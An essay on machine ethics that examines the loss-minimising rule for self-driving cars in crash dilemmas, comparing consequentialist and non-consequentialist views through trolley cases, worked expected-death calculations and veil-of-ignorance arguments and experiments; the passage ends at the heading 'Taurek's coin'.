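# The loss-minimising rule for self-driving cars: consequentialist and non-consequentialist principles in road dilemmas

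## Two kinds of moral principle for machines

Machine ethics is the study of which moral principles should govern what machines do, and how to build those principles in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Anderson, a pioneer of the field, describes its goal as a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, or a set of them, when choosing how to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes this subject from the ethics of how people use machines, treating AI systems first as tools and then as subjects with an ethics of their own.

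The self-driving car is one of the field's most discussed examples because it could end up in a situation where someone will die whatever it does. The loss-minimising rule is a very simple principle for such a situation. Under this rule, the car chooses the action with the fewest expected deaths, counting every person equally. Whether the rule is acceptable depends on a long-standing dispute between philosophers who judge actions by their outcomes alone and those who do not.

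### Why the choice comes before the crash

Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, explains why car makers must decide in advance how a self-driving car will respond when it can't stop in time. Cars are heavy and fast, and they share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and animals that nobody can fully predict, so even a very safe car will sometimes face this situation. Nyholm compares ignoring this to leaving the lifeboats off the Titanic because she was thought unsinkable. Handing control back to the person inside often won't work, because human reactions are too slow, so the software must already contain a response. Where several responses are possible and each puts different people at risk, the choice among them is an ethical one. A human driver who finds the road blocked has perhaps a second to react, and few people would call what she does a decision. Engineers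 make their choice long before the crash, with time to think, and it applies to every car that runs the software.

A company can also make such a choice without noticing. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Leaving jaywalkers out of the software was a policy about them, even though nobody at Uber weighed one life against another.

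The most famous attempt at a policy for machines is the three laws of robotics, which Isaac Asimov introduced in his story *Runaround* (1942). Under the First Law a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Suppose a car that obeys this law faces what can be called the barrier case, in which staying on course kills three pedestrians who are crossing lawfully, and swerving into a barrier kills the car's one passenger. The law forbids swerving because it injures the passenger. It also forbids staying on course, because that injures the pedestrians or, on a gentler description, lets them come to harm through inaction. The car has no instruction, since the law doesn't rank either option above the other.

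The word "harm" causes trouble of its own. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a robot bodyguard that injures a would-be assassin. The robot has certainly damaged the assassin's interests, but has it wronged him? A ban on all damage looks unsustainable, and Tasioulas suspects that even a ban on wronging people is too strict for the dilemmas a robot may face. (Asimov never claimed that his laws could cope with everything. Many of the stories are about the problems they cause.)

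An engineer could repair the law in two obvious ways. She could use a consequentialist rule and tell the robot to harm as few people as possible, which makes the number of victims decisive. Or she could use a non-consequentialist rule that ranks the two halves of the law, so that injuring someone is worse than failing to prevent an injury. The way a death comes about then matters as well as the number of deaths.

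### Consequentialism and non-consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that the right act or rule is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by total welfare and gives equal weight to equal benefits and harms, whoever receives them. In the barrier case, a consequentialist who is counting deaths has the car swerve, so that one person dies rather than three. That the person who dies is the car's owner matters to her only if it affects the outcome in some further way, such as by putting people off buying the car.

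Non-consequentialism is the view that rights, duties, fairness or responsibility can make the act with the best outcome wrong. Its main branch is deontology, the ethics of duty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) defines in opposition to consequentialism. In the pavement case, an obstacle blocks the road. Staying on course kills the car's five passengers, and swerving onto the pavement kills one bystander. Counting deaths again favours the swerve. A non-consequentialist can object that the bystander has a right not to have a car driven at him, and that saving five lives does not override it. Philosophers call such a rule a constraint, meaning that it forbids harming someone in a certain way even to prevent greater harm.

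Non-consequentialists can still care about numbers. As Kamm (2024) describes their position, they deny that bringing about the greater good is always right, but they can let consequences matter in some ways. Someone who refuses to swerve in the pavement case can consistently swerve in the barrier case.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge acts or rules by their results. Act consequentialists hold that an act is wrong exactly when some other available act would have produced more good. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong when it breaks the rules whose general adoption would have the best results, or the best expected results, since nobody knows the actual ones in advance. The two theories can lead to different verdicts in the pavement case. An act consequentialist would swerve, because then one person dies instead of five. A rule consequentialist would consider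 what would happen if every car mounted the pavement whenever doing so saved more people, and everybody knew this. Perhaps people would stop walking beside busy roads. If such harms outweighed the lives saved, the better rule would keep cars off pavements, and swerving would be wrong even when it saved five people and killed one.

A program is a set of rules, but that doesn't settle the choice in favour of moral rules, because the program may consist of an instruction to calculate afresh in every crash. The loss-minimising rule is such an instruction, and consequentialists have hardly ever recommended that people live by case-by-case calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives four reasons against it: people often lack the information; getting it can take more time and effort than the stakes justify; people make mistakes, especially in a hurry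 or when their own interests are involved; and nobody can trust neighbours who will break a promise whenever they calculate that doing so would produce more good.

The third reason is much weaker for cars, because a computer calculates quickly and has no family to favour. The shortage of information remains, because no sensor can establish who would survive an impact. The worry about trust also remains, though philosophers dispute it even in the case of humans.

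Rule consequentialists also weigh the burden of teaching a code of rules against its benefits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a simple code has a value of *n* once people accept it, and the burden of teaching it is 1. A more demanding code has a value of *n* + 5, but the burden of teaching it is 7. The simple code is therefore better, with a net value of *n* − 1 rather than *n* − 2. The difference in burden is much smaller for software, because copying a complicated rule into a million cars takes hardly more effort than copying a simple one. Some of the burden remains, because pedestrians and other drivers still have to learn what the cars will do.

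### The trolley cases

Most arguments about crashes are modelled on a few imaginary cases about runaway trams. The original case comes from Foot's article on abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is hanged for a certain crime. The judge cannot find the culprit, so he can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man. Both men can save five people by causing one death. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer towards the one man, but she thought most people would be appalled by the idea of the judge framing someone.

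In Thomson's (1985) version in *The Trolley Problem*, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by standing next to a switch can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. Thomson thought the bystander may turn it but doesn't have to, and she shared some people's discomfort at the idea. In her next case, someone is standing on a footbridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by dropping something heavy in front of it. The only heavy thing within reach is a very large man leaning over the railing. Everyone Thomson told about this case said that pushing him would be wrong.

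Philosophers' answers roughly follow this pattern, though many dissent. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 63 per cent of the 1,736 respondents to the *Trolley problem* question accepted or leaned towards throwing the switch, and 13 per cent accepted or leaned towards leaving it alone. Of the 1,740 respondents to the *Footbridge* question, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. If the same people answered both questions, as the totals suggest, at least about two in five would turn the trolley onto one person but would not endorse pushing one person in front of it.

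These verdicts are puzzling together because in all three trolley cases one person dies if the agent acts and five die if he does not, so a consequentialist who counts only deaths must give the same answer each time. Anyone who accepts the usual verdicts has to find another difference between the switch and the footbridge that matters enough to outweigh four lives. Foot looked for it in the duties not to injure and to give aid, and Thomson in the rights of the person who dies, but every solution has been disputed. Even the verdict on the bystander is less secure than it looks from the survey. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that Thomson later stopped believing she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and calls this change of mind a mistake. A consequentialist can avoid the puzzle more simply by saying that the common reaction to the footbridge is an error.

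Nyholm warns car makers against relying too heavily on these cases. The cases fix every outcome with certainty, set aside who is responsible for what, and omit most of the detail of real roads. They are useful for the narrower task of testing principles. If a principle gives an unacceptable answer when only the number of deaths and the manner of killing vary, adding realistic detail is unlikely to make it acceptable.

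### Building a principle into a machine

Tasioulas roughly distinguishes two ways for engineers to build a chosen principle into a car. In top-down design, programmers write the principle as explicit instructions, which makes the machine's behaviour highly predictable. In bottom-up design, developers train the machine on many past decisions, and it extrapolates from them to new situations. Designers can also combine the two.

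The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a working system of each kind. MoralDM, which is top-down, uses utilitarian reasoning unless a choice involves a "sacred value", in which case it is less sensitive to consequences. Marcello Guarini took a bottom-up approach, training a neural network on moral dilemmas and their supposedly correct answers so that it could classify new ones. He concluded that learning from cases was not sufficient by itself.

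Bottom-up learning is poorly suited to crashes. Crashes are rare, so they supply little training data, and LaCroix points out that a real dilemma may have no obviously correct answer to train towards. Developers could fill the gap with the public's survey answers, but LaCroix objects that a machine's score against such answers measures how closely it agrees with people on average, and the average person may be mistaken. Developers who rely on learning still choose a policy, but they do so by selecting examples, which makes the choice harder to inspect.

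Top-down design needs an exact statement of the principle, and consequentialism appears to have an advantage here. Tasioulas observes that if something like utilitarianism is correct, morality rests on a single very general principle and some daunting calculations, and the prospects for machines with moral expertise may seem bright. The prospects look bleak if morality instead requires judgement in context, drawing on many values and on emotions such as guilt and empathy, with no general principles to apply mechanically.

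This seems right about whole moral theories and less so about particular rules of the road. Classic utilitarianism is itself fairly complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks it into eleven claims, including that only pleasure and pain have value and that an act's rightness depends on its actual results, whatever anyone could have foreseen. A car has to act before its actual results are known, so a programmer would have to give up the second of these claims. The loss-minimising rule avoids most of this complexity by counting only deaths, but it still needs an estimate of everyone's chance of dying. A flat prohibition such as "never mount the pavement" needs only the position of the kerb, and could easily serve as a non-consequentialist constraint. The kind of morality that is hard to program is one in which many values compete and no rule settles the conflicts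 between them.

Tasioulas also thinks that engineers need not wait for philosophers to agree, because rival theories share a core of basic standards. This is reassuring for ordinary driving but helps much less in the pavement case, where the theories diverge.

Being easy to program doesn't make a principle more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, as an example of an absurd theory, the view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. That theory has one principle and one quantity to track, so it would be far easier to program than utilitarianism. How hard a principle is to program depends on sensors, data and the skill of engineers, which change from year to year and have no bearing on whether a bystander has a right not to be run over.

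Defenders of the loss-minimising rule can fairly reply that a principle no engineer can implement is useless to a car maker, and that a simple rule is easier to test and to explain to the public. These are good reasons to install a rule, and a rule consequentialist would count them among its benefits. But someone can accept all of them and still believe that the rule wrongs the bystander in the pavement case.

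## The loss-minimising rule, stated exactly

In the last second before a crash, a self-driving car may have several actions open to it, such as braking in its lane or swerving to one side. To apply the loss-minimising rule, the software takes each action *a* in turn, estimates every person's probability of dying if the car does *a*, and adds up the results:

*D*(*a*) = *p*₁(*a*) + *p*₂(*a*) + … + *p*ₙ(*a*)

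Here *n* is the number of people the crash might kill, inside the car or outside it, and *p*₁(*a*) is the first person's probability of dying. The total, *D*(*a*), is the expected number of deaths. The car takes the action with the lowest total.

"Expected" is a technical term for the average over many repetitions. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is one, although the reactor will kill either nobody or 10,000 people.

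The rule is a special case of a general formula. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, suggests that a car could multiply the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. If severity is the number of deaths, the total is *D*. Suppose two pedestrians have chances of dying of 0.5 and 0.4, and that one's fate doesn't affect the other's. Both die with probability 0.2 and exactly one dies with probability 0.5, so the expected number of deaths is (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.5) = 0.9. Adding 0.5 and 0.4 gives the same number, and this method works even if their fates are connected, for instance because the second pedestrian dies only if the first one does. For ten people, the software therefore needs only ten probabilities for each action, rather than one for each of the 1,024 combinations of who lives and who dies.

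### A worked example

A car with one passenger rounds a bend and finds four pedestrians in the road, with a cyclist in the next lane. If the car brakes in its lane, it will still hit the pedestrians, whose chances of dying are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, but the passenger and the cyclist will be safe. If the car swerves, it misses the pedestrians, but the cyclist's chance of dying is 0.9 and the passenger's is 0.1.

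*D*(brake) = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2

*D*(swerve) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0

So the car swerves, even though this makes it more likely that somebody dies. If each person's fate is independent of the others', the chance that nobody dies is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 22 per cent, when the car brakes, and 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, when it swerves. Braking has the higher expected number of deaths because it can kill two, three or four people at once. Someone who cared most about avoiding any deaths would brake, and so would someone who thought it wrong to expose one person to a 90 per cent risk.

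### What the formula leaves out

If two people change places and each takes on the other's chance of dying, *D* stays the same. The formula does not include anyone's name, job or character. Personal traits can still affect the verdict indirectly, because some people are more likely than others to die in a given crash. Goodall quotes crash statistics in which a driver of 70 is three times as likely to die as a driver of 20 in a comparable collision, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A car that could recognise such differences and had to hit one of two otherwise identical vehicles would hit the young driver rather than the old one, and the sober driver rather than the drunk one. It would also hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Goodall expects many people to find that sort of choice unfair, because it targets those who paid for safety.

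Engineers can avoid this by leaving such facts out of the estimates. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, do so in software that predicts harm from speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the victim is inside a vehicle, but not from age or sex. This makes the estimates less accurate, so a car that treats a frail man as average will sometimes choose the action that really has more expected deaths. Taken literally, the loss-minimising rule requires the best estimates available, including those that depend on age.

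The rule adds deaths together. The fifth death counts as much as the first, and a 10 per cent risk to each of ten people counts the same as certain death for one. *D* is the same whether a danger is spread across many people or concentrated on one, though many people would rather spread it. Geisslinger and colleagues worry about this, and their software has a separate term that penalises unequal risks.

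The formula also leaves out how a death comes about. Hübner and White (2018) press this objection in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* with two of Foot's cases. In one, a doctor can give all of a scarce drug to a patient who needs a huge dose, or use it to save five others. In the other, he can save five patients only by killing a sixth for his organs. Foot thought the doctor may withhold the drug from the one patient but may not kill anyone for organs. In both cases, one person dies if the doctor saves the five, and five die if he doesn't, so *D* does not distinguish them. A defender of the rule can reply that it applies only to cars, but she then has to explain why the difference between killing and letting die should matter in hospitals but not on roads.

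Under the rule, it also doesn't matter who caused the danger or who owns the car. A man who ran into the road for a bet counts as one person, and so does the woman who bought the car and is sitting in it. A driving system could be built to follow a different rule. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one with a "selfish" mode, which counts only the risk to the car itself.

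Finally, the rule doesn't determine which action to take when two have the same total, as when the car must kill either its only passenger or a single pedestrian. The public isn't indifferent between these. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports an average approval rate of 23 per cent among Americans asked about sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. A designer therefore needs a second rule for ties, such as staying in lane or choosing at random. This second rule could be non-consequentialist without adding to the expected deaths.

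Exact ties will be rare, because two estimates hardly ever agree to the last decimal place. Near-ties are probably the bigger practical problem. If braking scores 0.500 and swerving scores 0.501, the rule favours braking, although no sensor is precise enough to justify that distinction. An engineer might sensibly treat small differences as ties, but would then use the second rule quite often.

### Four test cases

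The barrier and pavement cases test two of these omissions, and two further cases test the others. In the age case, staying on course kills an eight-year-old, and swerving kills two eighty-year-olds. In the crossing case, staying on course kills three adults crossing against a red light, and swerving kills one bystander on the pavement. A bystander here is someone who did not create the danger and is not in its path unless the car is steered at them. Every outcome is certain, so each probability is 0 or 1 and *D* is the number of deaths.

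| Case | Deaths if the car stays on course | Deaths if it swerves | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 3 pedestrians crossing lawfully | 1 passenger | Swerve |
| Pavement | 5 passengers | 1 bystander | Swerve |
| Age | 1 child of eight | 2 people aged eighty | Stay |
| Crossing | 3 adults crossing illegally | 1 bystander | Swerve |

Each verdict depends only on the two numbers. In the barrier case the car kills the person who relies on it for transport, and in the pavement case it kills someone who was in no danger until it turned. The car stays on course only in the age case, but the rule does not favour staying on course as such. If the child were on the other side and the two old people were straight ahead, the car would swerve into the child. The crossing case is perhaps the hardest to defend, because the person who dies is the only one of the four who was both obeying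 the law and out of danger.

### Rules that are easy to confuse with it

A car could instead minimise collisions. According to Cosmos' *Putting machines in the drivers seat*, the AI writer J. Storrs Hall regards the trolley problem as a technical problem rather than a moral one, and would design the machine to cause as few accidents as possible. This aim is sensible for ordinary driving, since most ways of preventing collisions also prevent deaths, but it does not help once a collision is certain. In the pavement case, the car has one collision whether it hits the obstacle, killing five people, or the bystander, killing one.

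Counting only some of the victims can reverse the result. For *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 crash scenarios to train and test a simulated driving agent. They described their utilitarian standard as minimising total casualties, but they labelled as correct the action with the fewest *pedestrian* casualties. By that count, the car in the pavement case should stay on course, because no pedestrian dies if it does and the five passengers are not counted.

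Another similar rule is to minimise injury, weighted by its severity. The two rules often agree. The interviewee in the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* thinks a car should graze several people rather than fatally injure one, and the loss-minimising rule gives the same answer. The rules can disagree when injuries are grave but not fatal. Suppose that braking gives one person a 20 per cent chance of dying and injures nobody else, while swerving gives one person a 10 per cent chance of dying and is certain to cost three others a leg. The loss-minimising rule has the car swerve, since 0.1 expected deaths is fewer than 0.2. This seems to me a clear mistake for a rule of the road to make, but correcting it requires deciding how much other injuries count relative to a death.

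If losing a leg counts as 0.3 of a death, swerving scores 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the car should brake. If it counts as 0.03, swerving scores 0.19 and the car should swerve.

Choosing the exchange rate is difficult. Goodall calls severity the most morally difficult part of his formula, and Geisslinger and colleagues decline to say in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Their software adds up each road user's risk (the probability of a collision times a harm score between 0 and 1) and divides by the number of road users. That number is the same for every action, so dividing by it doesn't change which action is best, and this part of their software has the same structure as *D*, with harm in place of death. Another approach converts everything into money, using figures such as the $9.4 million that the US Department of Transportation has recommended as the value of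 preventing a death. Goodall points out that a car minimising the cost of damage would hit the cheaper of two vehicles.

The life-year rule chooses the action that loses the fewest expected years of remaining life. It reverses the verdict in the age case because an eight-year-old has many more expected years left than two eighty-year-olds combined.

A car could also be programmed to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. The people in danger presumably want to live, their families want them to live, and strangers may have preferences too. Suppose the passenger in the barrier case is a singer with millions of fans. If the fans' preferences count, they could outweigh those of the three pedestrians and everyone who loves them. The loss-minimising rule gives the fans no weight, because the crash cannot kill them.

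### Counting heads and counting welfare

Writers on self-driving cars often call the loss-minimising rule utilitarian. Bonnefon and colleagues use the word for cars that minimise casualties, and *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) uses "utilitarian programming" for protecting the greatest number of people. The label is convenient but inaccurate, because utilitarians judge outcomes by welfare rather than by the number of people harmed, which is the rule's only measure.

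Utilitarians insist on impartiality. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Peter Singer's comparison with a pair of scales, which "take no account of whose interests they are weighing". But Singer's scales also favour the stronger interest, and two people's interests in staying alive may be unequal. If one has sixty happy years ahead of her and the other a few months of pain, a utilitarian who knew this would have to take it into account. An instruction to maximise utility can therefore conflict with an instruction to ignore whose lives are at stake.

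The loss-minimising rule also conflicts with utilitarianism over deaths outside the crash. Suppose the car must kill either one surgeon or two people whose deaths would affect nobody else's safety, and that ten patients will die without the surgeon. A utilitarian would normally spare her. The loss-minimising rule has the car kill her, but only because *n* includes only the people the crash itself might kill. If *n* also included her patients, killing her would score 11 and killing the other two would score 2. Anyone who wants a rule that ignores people's jobs therefore has to leave out deaths outside the crash, which is odd for someone who cares only about outcomes.

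A utilitarian must also count any fear that keeps people from walking beside busy roads, but *D* excludes that fear. *D* also excludes animals, so under the loss-minimising rule a car should run over any number of dogs to avoid the slightest increase in expected human deaths.

A utilitarian may still support the rule for practical reasons. A car cannot measure anyone's future happiness in half a second, and programming it to try might lead to terrible mistakes or frighten the public. A utilitarian's support then depends on evidence, and better sensors could in principle change her mind. Someone who believes every person's life has equal worth can support the rule more firmly, but she isn't trying to maximise utility.

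### Public proposals and the optimising outlook

Several authors have proposed something close to the rule. Bracanović reports that Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller want governments to impose one ethics setting on all self-driving cars, which they sum up as "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" The maxim mentions harm rather than deaths, so it could equally mean a rule that weights harms by severity. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse called for regulation that makes cars minimise risk impartially between the people inside and those outside. They argued that without regulation, buyers would choose cars that protect passengers, and more people would be killed or injured as a result. They also asked whether cars should avoid hitting animals, which takes their view beyond a count of human deaths.

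Of these, Kirchmair comes closest to the exact rule. He argues that because states have a duty to protect life, harm minimisation should have a prominent role in programming cars, potentially even where saving a larger group means killing a smaller one. Goodall is more cautious. He would start with widely accepted rules, such as preferring injuries to deaths and protecting vulnerable road users first, and have the car brake and evade wherever those rules conflict or give no clear answer.

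Most of these proposals assume that a car should minimise or maximise something. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes teachers making the same assumption when they asked their students what a self-driving car should "optimise over" in a potential collision. The options were total lives, the lives of the car's occupants, and the total insurance payout. The students thought the question reasonable, and noticed that each answer served a particular group or organisation.

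Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises the outlook that makes the question seem natural. He thinks AI scientists tend to treat optimisation as the core of rationality, and that this draws them towards preference-based utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whatever best fulfils people's preferences overall. His main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book *Human Compatible* he reads as taking this view for granted. Tasioulas believes the objections to it are fatal. Preferences may be racist, based on false information, or a way of coping with oppression. Adding them up also threatens people's rights. If enough Romans enjoy watching lions eat Christians, their preferences could outweigh the Christians' preference to stay alive.

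The loss-minimising rule avoids much of this, because racist preferences and a crowd's enjoyment, however large the crowd, have no effect on *D*. Tasioulas also argues that values are plural and sometimes incommensurable, so a choice may have several acceptable answers and no best one. His example is choosing between a career in teaching and one in surgery. This is a more serious problem for the rule, which always produces a ranking, but only because it ignores every value except survival. Three deaths are plainly worse than one if nothing else matters. Tasioulas has in mind comparisons such as whether three deaths are worse than one death that violates somebody's rights, and the formula ranks these outcomes without counting the rights violation.

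He also holds that people care about how decisions are made as well as their results. An accurate cancer diagnosis may be equally welcome from a doctor or a machine, but a prison sentence from a robot judge would sacrifice something valuable even if it were less biased than a human judge's. A crash leaves no time for human judgement, so for cars this concern applies mainly to the people who write the rule in advance. Tasioulas complains that corporate, bureaucratic and political elites make most such choices with little democratic control. A legislature could answer that complaint by adopting the loss-minimising rule after a public debate.

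It could not answer the objection about rights in the same way, since a majority can vote to violate rights. The bystander in the pavement case may have as strong a right to his life as the Christian in the arena. But saving five people is a far better reason for killing someone than entertaining a crowd, so a person who condemns the arena can still think the car should swerve.

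## Why save the greater number?

The obvious reason to swerve in the barrier case is that three deaths are worse than one. Some philosophers deny this, and others accept it but doubt that it settles what the car should do. One argument for the loss-minimising rule avoids the question. It appeals only to what each person wants for herself before the crash, and it has three premises:

1. Nobody knows which place she will occupy in a future crash.
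2. Each person wants the best possible chance of surviving it.
3. The loss-minimising rule gives each person that chance.

So each person has a reason to accept the rule, including the passenger who later dies under it. The argument rests on an *ex ante* judgement of the rule, made before anyone knows who will be in danger. An *ex post* judgement is made once this is known.

Suppose someone will be one of the four people in the barrier case and is equally likely to be any of them. If the car swerves, only the passenger dies, so her chance of dying is 1/4. If it stays on course, her chance is 3/4. She should want the car to swerve even if she cares only about herself.

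The same holds for any crash in which she is equally likely to be any of the *n* people involved. If the car does *a*, her chance of dying is the average of everyone's chances, *D*(*a*)/*n*. Since *n* is the same for every action, the action with the fewest expected deaths is also the safest for her.

### Harsanyi, Gogoll and Müller

The economist John Harsanyi worked out the general form of this reasoning in the 1950s. He imagined a self-interested person choosing between societies with an equal chance of being anyone in them, and argued that she would choose the one with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls later called this sort of imagined ignorance a "veil of ignorance", but his choosers know less. As Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, they know nothing about their odds, and Rawls thought they would follow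 maximin, making the worst-off person as well off as possible. Nyholm reports that Derek Leben has based a rival rule for cars on Rawls's version. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming equal odds.

The choice of rule also depends on what the chooser wants. Harsanyi's conclusion is about welfare, and a person who wanted the longest expected life, rather than the best chance of surviving the crash, would choose the life-year rule.

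Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller apply the ex ante argument to cars. They argue that letting each owner choose how her car behaves in a crash, as some writers propose, would probably create a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each person does best for herself by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

A small example shows how this could happen. Two cars meet on a narrow bridge, one carrying one person and the other carrying two, and exactly one car will go over the edge. A car can give way by going over itself. If neither gives way, each is equally likely to go over. A car that minimises deaths gives way only when it is the one with a single person in it, and a car that protects its passengers never gives way. A traveller who is equally likely to be any of the three people has these chances of dying:

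| | Other car minimises deaths | Other car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Her car protects its passengers | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A passenger is safer in a car that protects its own passengers, whatever the other car does. But if both cars protect their own passengers, her chance of dying is 1/2, compared with 1/3 if both minimise deaths. Real buyers seem to be drawn to protective cars too, since Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of death-minimising cars for others but would rather ride in protective ones. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should make one impartial setting mandatory.

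The passenger in the barrier case might complain that all he got from the rule was his own death. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* answers a similar complaint about introducing self-driving cars at all. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is much safer than going by boat, it is right to advise a friend to fly, even if his plane crashes. Similarly, the rule may have been in the passenger's interest when the state adopted it, although it later led to his death.

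### Someone who never rides in a car

The weak point of the argument is its assumption of equal odds, because hardly anyone is equally likely to be the passenger and each of the pedestrians. A woman who walks everywhere, for example, can only be one of the three pedestrians in the barrier case, where the rule saves her life by making the car swerve. In the pavement case she can only be the bystander. There the rule has the car kill her to save five passengers, when she would be unharmed if it stayed on course.

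An imaginary town has a million people who only walk and a million who only ride. Each year it has one crash like the barrier case and one like the pavement case. The table shows the overall effect of four possible rules, in yearly deaths per million people.

| Rule | Walkers | Riders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Protect people outside the car | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Protect passengers | 4 | 0 | 2 |
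| Never swerve | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The walker still doesn't know whether she will be in the road, on the pavement or nowhere near a crash, and she still wants the best chance of survival. The third premise, that the loss-minimising rule gives each person the best chance, is false. The rule gives her a better chance than two of the other rules do, but a rule that protected people outside the car would reduce her risk to zero. Riders would be safest under the rule that protects passengers.

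In this town, the loss-minimising rule is the second-best rule for both riders and walkers, so a defender could call it a sensible compromise. But that ranking depends on the mix of crashes. If there were ten pavement crashes for every barrier crash, ten walkers per million would die each year under the loss-minimising rule and only three if cars never swerved. A compromise also depends on bargaining power, because riders who could impose the rule that protects passengers would have no self-interested reason to settle for less.

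Alternatively, the defender could ask the walker to choose as if she might turn out to be a rider. She would then pick the rule with the lowest average loss. But she knows that she isn't a rider, so the argument no longer appeals to her own interests. It needs the moral premise that the fair way to choose a rule is to imagine an equal chance of being anyone, which many people would accept.

Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, argues for a different idea of fairness, in which people's share of an institution's burdens should reflect their share of its benefits. The loss-minimising rule exposes walkers and riders in the town to the same risk, though riders benefit far more from the cars. The complaint is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much walkers benefit too. Bracanović supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-driving cars cut road deaths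 from 100 a year to 50 even before anyone programs them for dilemmas, and some of the people saved would presumably be on foot.

Nyholm objects to setting moral values aside and asking what self-interested people would choose. He says that after a crash, people will want to know whether a clear moral value or principle directly justified what the car did. The walker's case supports his objection, because the argument applies to her only if we add a moral premise.

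### Experiments with the veil

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether thinking behind a veil of ignorance changes people's moral judgements. In its self-driving car study, a car could stay on its path and kill nine pedestrians, or swerve and kill its one passenger. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the pedestrians. The instructions explained that they would therefore have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve, and a 9 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on its path. After saying what they would want, they answered the ordinary policy question, which gave no odds of being one person or another. The study compared these second answers with those of a control group.

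The veil group was more likely to favour the policy that saved the nine. Huang and colleagues found similar effects in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real choice between a more effective charity and a less effective one. They also report that anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer or number), reasoning about probabilities and ordinary perspective-taking could not explain the effects.

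*Moral Decision Making* objects that the instructions for the first stage told participants to respond "from a purely self-interested perspective". Bruno and colleagues report another criticism, that a 9 in 10 chance of being among those saved encourages selfishness. It does, but anyone with an equal chance of being each of ten people has a 9 in 10 chance of being in the group of nine. If the researchers had made the two sides equally likely, each participant would have been nine times as likely to be the passenger as to be any particular pedestrian, which would not have been impartial. And the main result comes from the second stage, when participants no longer had a personal stake.

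The experiments are good evidence that the exercise changes people's minds. Greene, Huang and Bazerman go further in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* and say that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. This follows only if people judge better after the exercise than before it, which depends on whether imagining equal odds is the right way to be impartial. The odds are also the same whether the car steers at someone or fails to avoid her, so people who think this difference matters can't express that view by choosing the better odds.

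Other veil-of-ignorance experiments have had different results, and people's choices seem to depend a good deal on what the veil hides and how they learn the facts. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation*, asked people who should get a scarce ventilator if they didn't know whether they were young or old. In two online studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, the exercise moved people towards saving younger patients, and older participants dropped their opposition to this. That result fits the life-year rule better than a plain count of deaths. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"*, describes an experiment in which people behind a veil gave priority to helping the least advantaged. Bruno and colleagues offered 239 Italian participants a maximin option as well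 as a utilitarian one in car dilemmas, and found signs that the veil's effect depended on the order in which people learned the facts.

### Taurek's coin

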